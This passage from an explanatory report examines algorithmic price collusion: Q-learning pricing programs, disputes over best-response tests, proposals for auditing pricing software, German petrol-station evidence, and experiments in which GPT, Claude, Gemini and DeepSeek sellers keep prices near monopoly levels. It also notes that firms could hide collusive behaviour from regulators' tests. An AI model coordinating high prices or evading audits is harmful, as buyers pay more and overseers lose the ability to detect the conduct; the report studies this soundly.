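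In another test, each program faced a scripted rival that started at a cooperative price and would punish any undercutting forever. 77 percent of the programs undercut it within four periods, so they evidently had not learned in general that undercutting invites retaliation. But they had not trained against this rival, and a program could still respond correctly to the one it did train against. Whether it does depends on what it could earn by behaving differently against that rival.

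### Are the programs playing best responses?

The two studies seem to contradict each other on this point. In the 2020 study, both programs played a best response in about half of sessions, and the average loss was only 0.2 percent. In the audit, both programs played a best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs. The average program could have earned 17.5 percent more against its own partner, and the median program 16.2 percent more.

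Part of the gap comes from training. The audit stopped after a fixed number of periods and restarted the market at random prices every 10,000 periods, while the original sessions ran without interruption until the strategies were stable. This difference appears to matter. With 100 possible prices, the audit's price index fell to 0.24, which by the demand formula is a profit gain of about 37 percent, compared with 70 percent in the 2020 paper. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule, and the average available gain fell to 10.4 percent. Five pairs are a small sample, but 10.4 percent is still about fifty times the loss reported in 2020.

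The rest of the gap probably comes from the studies calculating different things. The audit calculated the best complete plan against the rival's frozen strategy, with a price for each of the 225 situations. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read it, the 2020 paper tested only whether a firm could gain by changing its price once, starting from the pair's usual prices, and then going back to its own learned strategy.

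The text of the 2020 paper supports both readings. Calvano and colleagues describe their benchmark as the best response to the rival's final strategy, and their appendix defines the loss relative to the maximum payoff such a response could achieve. That sounds like a plan for every period. But they also say that they found the values by solving "a system of linear equations", which link the value of each price to the value of the situation it leads to. If the firm keeps to its learned strategy after charging that price, its later prices are already known and the equations are linear. If it can choose the best price in every later period, each equation contains a maximum and the system is not linear.

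The narrower reading also fits the numbers better. A loss of 0.2 percent against the best complete plan would be very hard to reconcile with a gain of 10.4 percent in pairs trained by the same rule. That gain is much easier to reconcile with losses from single changes. The 2020 paper puts the average loss across all 225 situations at 1.8 percent. At a discount factor of 0.95, an improvement worth that much in every period would add up to 20 times as much, or 36 percent, so a total of 10 or 17 percent is quite possible.

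The audit's reading is therefore probably right, although the published text does not prove it. Calvano and colleagues have placed their original code in a public archive, and checking it should settle the matter. They do not appear to have replied to the audit yet.

If the reading is right, the 2020 finding is weaker than its wording suggests, and the paper's statement that there is "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms" does not follow. Checking single changes is enough when the check covers every situation, because if no single change is profitable in any of them, a longer plan can't be profitable either. A check limited to the usual prices can miss a plan that starts with an unprofitable price cut and recovers the loss later.

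Such plans exist because the programs rarely encountered most of the situations in their tables, and their responses there are erratic. A firm that knew its rival's table could steer the rival into situations where the rival happens to charge a high price. The size of the gain suggests that the best plans do this. In the audit's main group, undercutting a rival that never reacted would have raised profit by only about 11 percent (0.035 on a profit of roughly 0.32). To gain 17.5 percent, a firm must sometimes get its rival to charge more than usual. So a cleverer competitor would not necessarily bring prices down to the competitive level.

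Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the deterrence is genuine for a one-period price cut but spurious for the best available deviation. Both sides can accept the first finding, since the audit reproduced the original result. The second bears on whether the high prices count as collusion under the definition that Calzolari and his co-authors use.

Bichler and colleagues cite an argument by Abada and his co-authors that high prices harm consumers whatever strategy produces them. Calzolari and his coauthors had a practical reason to care about the strategy, because firms would soon drop programs that fell far short of the maximum profit. The programs in the audit do earn less than they could, but a firm would find that out only by knowing its rival's strategy in detail or by experimenting at some cost.

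## Proposals for competition law, and evidence from markets and language models

Competition law mostly targets agreements, so firms whose pricing programs learn genuine collusion are probably not breaking it. The US Supreme Court described tacit collusion in 1993 as "not in itself unlawful". Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, explain that courts struggle to tell tacit collusion from independent decisions by firms that take their rivals into account. Remedies are also difficult, and Judge Breyer asked in 1988 how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions.

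A plaintiff can win without direct proof of an agreement, but needs additional evidence that tends to exclude independent action. Programs that learn separately don't exchange emails or hold meetings that could serve as that evidence.

In their 2019 survey, Calvano and colleagues said only that traditional policy tools "may have to be reconsidered" if algorithms sustain collusion better than people do, but a year later they made a specific proposal.

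### The 2020 proposal: test the pricing rules

*Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano, Calzolari, Joseph Harrington and colleagues, *Science*, 2020) divides collusion into three stages. Managers communicate, adopt a pricing rule that punishes undercutting, and then charge high prices. The table shows what an investigator can find at each stage.

| | Communication | Collusive pricing rule | High prices |
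|---|---|---|---|
| Human managers | Present and discoverable | Hidden and not discoverable | Visible but hard to evaluate |
| Learning algorithms | Absent | Hidden but discoverable | Visible but hard to evaluate |

When managers set prices, courts focus on whether they communicated with competitors. The FBI, for example, secretly taped members of a cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive, as they conspired in a Hawaiian hotel room. Courts avoid judging the prices themselves because the competitive level depends on costs and demand that outsiders cannot measure precisely. Nor can courts observe the managers' pricing rules, which exist only in their heads, and if the threat of a price war works, no price war occurs. When prices do fall sharply, the cause may be lower costs or weak demand.

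An authority can run a firm's pricing program in a controlled environment, simulate a price cut and record the response while holding costs and demand fixed. Calzolari and his coauthors therefore proposed that competition policy shift its attention from communication to pricing rules, and they offered their forced price-cut test as a model. A temporary price war would be evidence of collusion, because colluding programs return to the high price, while prices would stay low under healthy competition.

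They also propose three research steps. Economists would first produce collusion in realistic simulated markets, where they know the competitive price and can recognise a high one. They would then examine the trained programs to find the rules behind the high prices. One candidate, besides price wars, is price matching, in which one firm changes its price and the other follows. Programs might also find rules that no economist has imagined, so the article suggests adding a second module that explains the program's strategy in words. Finally, computer scientists would constrain the learning process so that programs do not learn collusive rules, much as they try to prevent racial and gender bias.

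The article describes two legal routes. The US Federal Trade Commission might ban certain pricing algorithms under its power to prohibit unfair methods of competition. Securities law provides a precedent, since a 2017 case against the trader Michael Coscia made certain programmed trading rules illegal. Alternatively, the law could hold firms responsible for whatever rules their algorithms learn, which would give them a reason to monitor their software. The authors acknowledge that many algorithms are opaque, that courts may resist technical evidence about them, and that regulation could remove real benefits, such as faster responses to changing markets.

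### What an audit could establish

The later dispute over the forced price-cut test mainly affects the second step. The test cannot confirm a reward-punishment scheme or rule out a more profitable longer plan, so it is too weak on its own to be a legal standard for collusion as Calzolari and his coauthors define it.

The criticism does not undermine the more basic idea that authorities can experiment on software in ways they cannot experiment on managers. An authority with copies of two simple programs could freeze one and calculate the best complete strategy against it, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did. But that calculation is feasible because a Q-table has only a few thousand entries, and a commercial program may respond to far more information.

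Hartline and colleagues see further problems with testing on simulated inputs. An authority can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and those it tries may differ from the ones the program receives in the market. A firm could also hide collusive behaviour from the test, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests.

They propose auditing the data a program records while in use. The audit estimates how much more the seller would have earned if it had replaced each price it charged with the best alternative, given the prices its rivals set. For this estimate, the program has to try other prices occasionally and record the results. A seller passes if the missed profit is close to zero.

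Suppose both firms in the 2020 market charged 1.78 in every period. Either firm would have earned about 10 percent more by charging 1.58 if its rival's prices had stayed the same, so both would fail the audit. They would fail whether the threat of retaliation or a stale estimate had kept them from cutting their prices. The audit therefore has the considerable advantage of not needing to settle whether the collusion was genuine or spurious.

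Its main weakness is that the authority may not know the seller's costs. Hartline and colleagues would pass a seller if its prices made sense at some plausible cost. Under the demand formula, a firm with a unit cost of about 1.35 would do best to charge 1.78 when its rival charges 1.78. The actual cost is 1, but if the authority cannot rule out 1.35, the firm passes. Hartline and colleagues accept that sellers can charge too much by acting as though their costs were higher. They consider this consistent with current law, which doesn't punish firms for what they may have been thinking privately.

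### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, who studied German petrol stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises the version they published in 2024. In local markets with two firms, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This suggests that the software affected competition between the stations, because a single adopter should also have gained if the software only helped a station judge its customers better.

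The markup over cost may have risen by 20 to 30 percent, the figure Calvano and colleagues report from the 2020 working paper. Its researchers could not observe when stations adopted the software and had to infer it from other data.

The study also cannot show how prices rose, because it has data on prices and margins but not on the programs' internal rules. The programs may have learned to punish undercutting. They may instead have matched price cuts so quickly that undercutting won few customers, which a programmer can arrange without any learning. Or both stations may have used the same supplier's software, which would raise the more familiar question of whether the supplier coordinated them.

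Other field studies leave similar doubts. Lee cites Musolff's finding that repricing patterns on Amazon were consistent with tacit collusion. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, cite a 2026 study by Adams and coauthors, which found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. Neither finding shows that the programs learned a reward-punishment scheme.

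### Sellers run by language models

Fish and her coauthors replaced the Q-learners in the 2020 market with large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They ran two sellers for 300 periods, each using a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. In each period, a seller received its instructions, its unit cost, up to 100 periods of past prices and its own past sales and profits. It also received the notes it had written in the previous period. The researchers did not give it the demand formula or tell it that its rival was a computer program, and the two sellers could not communicate.

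The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the model to maximise long-run profit. The first also told it not to undermine profitability, while the second reminded it that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but were substantially higher with the first, where total profit came close to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues obtained similar results with the newer GPT-5.2.

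They then looked for retaliation. On average, sellers answered a rival's low price by lowering their own, and the response faded over several periods. The response was stronger under the instructions that produced higher prices. This pattern fits a reward-punishment scheme, although the evidence comes from ordinary play rather than a forced price cut.

Fish and colleagues also rewound the simulation, replaced a seller's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran it again. The seller then set substantially higher prices. But in the original runs, only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the sellers' plans mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues therefore describe concern about price wars as one contributing factor.

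Lee extended the experiment to four sellers and to models from four companies, using each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as its settings allowed. The competitive price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table gives averages over the last 50 of 200 periods, for 20 runs of each combination. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 periods.

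| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain (%) | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2 | 5 |

The GPT sellers earned little because their prices usually drifted far above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Mixing models did not reliably bring prices down, although prices came close to the competitive level in the market with one seller of each kind. Lee cautions that the ranking of models will not last, since companies replace their models every few months.

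Lee calls the high-profit outcomes collusion, but the evidence of punishment is weak. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers lowered their price in response to only 22 percent of new undercuts, and Claude sellers to only 18 percent. Yet a firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the other three charged the monopoly price would raise its profit in that period from 0.20 to 0.34. If rivals seldom retaliated, the sellers were overlooking a profitable move, which Calzolari and his coauthors would call spurious collusion. But some undercuts were as small as one cent, and Lee did not force larger ones, so a deep cut might have provoked a stronger response.

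Undercutting also complicates holding each firm responsible for its algorithm's rules, because the firms that do most to raise prices may not be the ones that profit most. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers kept prices up by starting and settling at high prices. The DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less and had a profit gain of 87 percent, against 59 percent for Gemini.

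Like the Q-learners, these sellers observe past prices, cannot communicate with each other, and pursue profit on their owners' instructions. They differ most in prior training. Q-learners start from nothing and take over a million periods to settle, whereas a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text. Most of Lee's markets that settled did so within about 30 periods. This speed largely removes the objection that algorithmic collusion takes too long to matter. But because language models have prior training, Lee's results are weaker evidence that programs can discover collusion from scratch.

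Prior training may also help sellers coordinate. In Lee's experiment, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, so firms that used the same model began at a common high price without communicating. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, however, prices stayed at 3.00, and each firm earned less than half of its competitive profit.

Researchers have begun to test the 2020 proposal's third step, preventing collusion, on language models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) found that changing the instructions reduced high prices but did not eliminate them. Changing the profits sellers received worked better, and adding a competitor that priced at random lowered prices most. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and coauthors with a similar result, in which external enforcement reduced collusion but a prohibition in the instructions did not.

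The Q-learners and language models were all set up to maximise their own firm's profit, and charging high prices often worked. An AI safety check on whether each program follows its owner's instructions could therefore miss the harm to buyers, which arises from how several programs respond to one another.

### Laws and cases in 2025 and 2026

Recent American laws mostly address firms that share software or data. California's governor approved one such law in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and coercing someone to adopt the algorithm's recommendations.

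The law does not cover firms whose own programs separately learn to collude. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, says that proprietary pricing tools "remain unaffected". It is less clear whether the law covers two competitors that independently use the same company's language model. That model might count as a common pricing algorithm, but a plaintiff would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

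California also made it easier to bring a case. A complaint under the state's antitrust law must still show that a conspiracy is plausible, but it no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. More plaintiffs may therefore get far enough to demand evidence from defendants, potentially including the pricing software.

New York's law covers only residential rents and took effect on 15 December 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) covers software that collects rents or similar data from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends rents or other lease terms. The law treats knowingly or recklessly setting rents on such recommendations as an unlawful agreement. It applies even if competing landlords use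 different software and the data are not confidential. Read literally, it could therefore cover a landlord whose separate program learns from rivals' advertised rents, although its main target is clearly shared software.

A lawsuit over California petrol prices follows the shared-software pattern. Rico (2026), in *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices*, reports that drivers' lawyers filed a proposed class action in June against Marathon, Circle K and other station operators. They allege that the operators gave confidential cost and sales data to Kalibrate, a fuel-pricing system, and that it helped them coordinate high prices. They also allege that the system discouraged operators from undercutting competitors by warning of a "downward spiral". Because the case concerns a common system and pooled data, a victory for the plaintiffs would not settle whether companies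 can break the law by using pricing programs that learn separately.

European law comes closer to that question. On 3 September 2026, the European Commission adopted guidelines on the EU's ban on abusing a dominant position (*Application of Article 102 TFEU*, 2026). In them, the European Commission (2026) explains that several firms can hold a dominant position together through tacit coordination, without any agreement. It expects that the growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of joint dominance.

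The Commission looks at whether firms share an understanding of how to coordinate, can monitor their rivals, can credibly deter deviation, and face too little outside competition to disrupt the arrangement. The deterrent resembles the reward-punishment scheme in Calzolari's work, but the Commission does not require proof that anyone threatened or carried out retaliation. A test that forces a price cut could help the Commission's case but is not essential.

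Algorithms that learn separately could therefore put firms in a dominant position together. That position is not itself illegal, and the guidelines deal only with conduct that excludes competitors. Two firms whose programs kept prices high without shutting anyone out would not commit the kind of abuse the guidelines describe. The Commission also notes that authorities have rarely used this part of the law against tacit coordination. The Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* (2026) points out that the guidelines bind only the Commission, though they may guide national courts and authorities.
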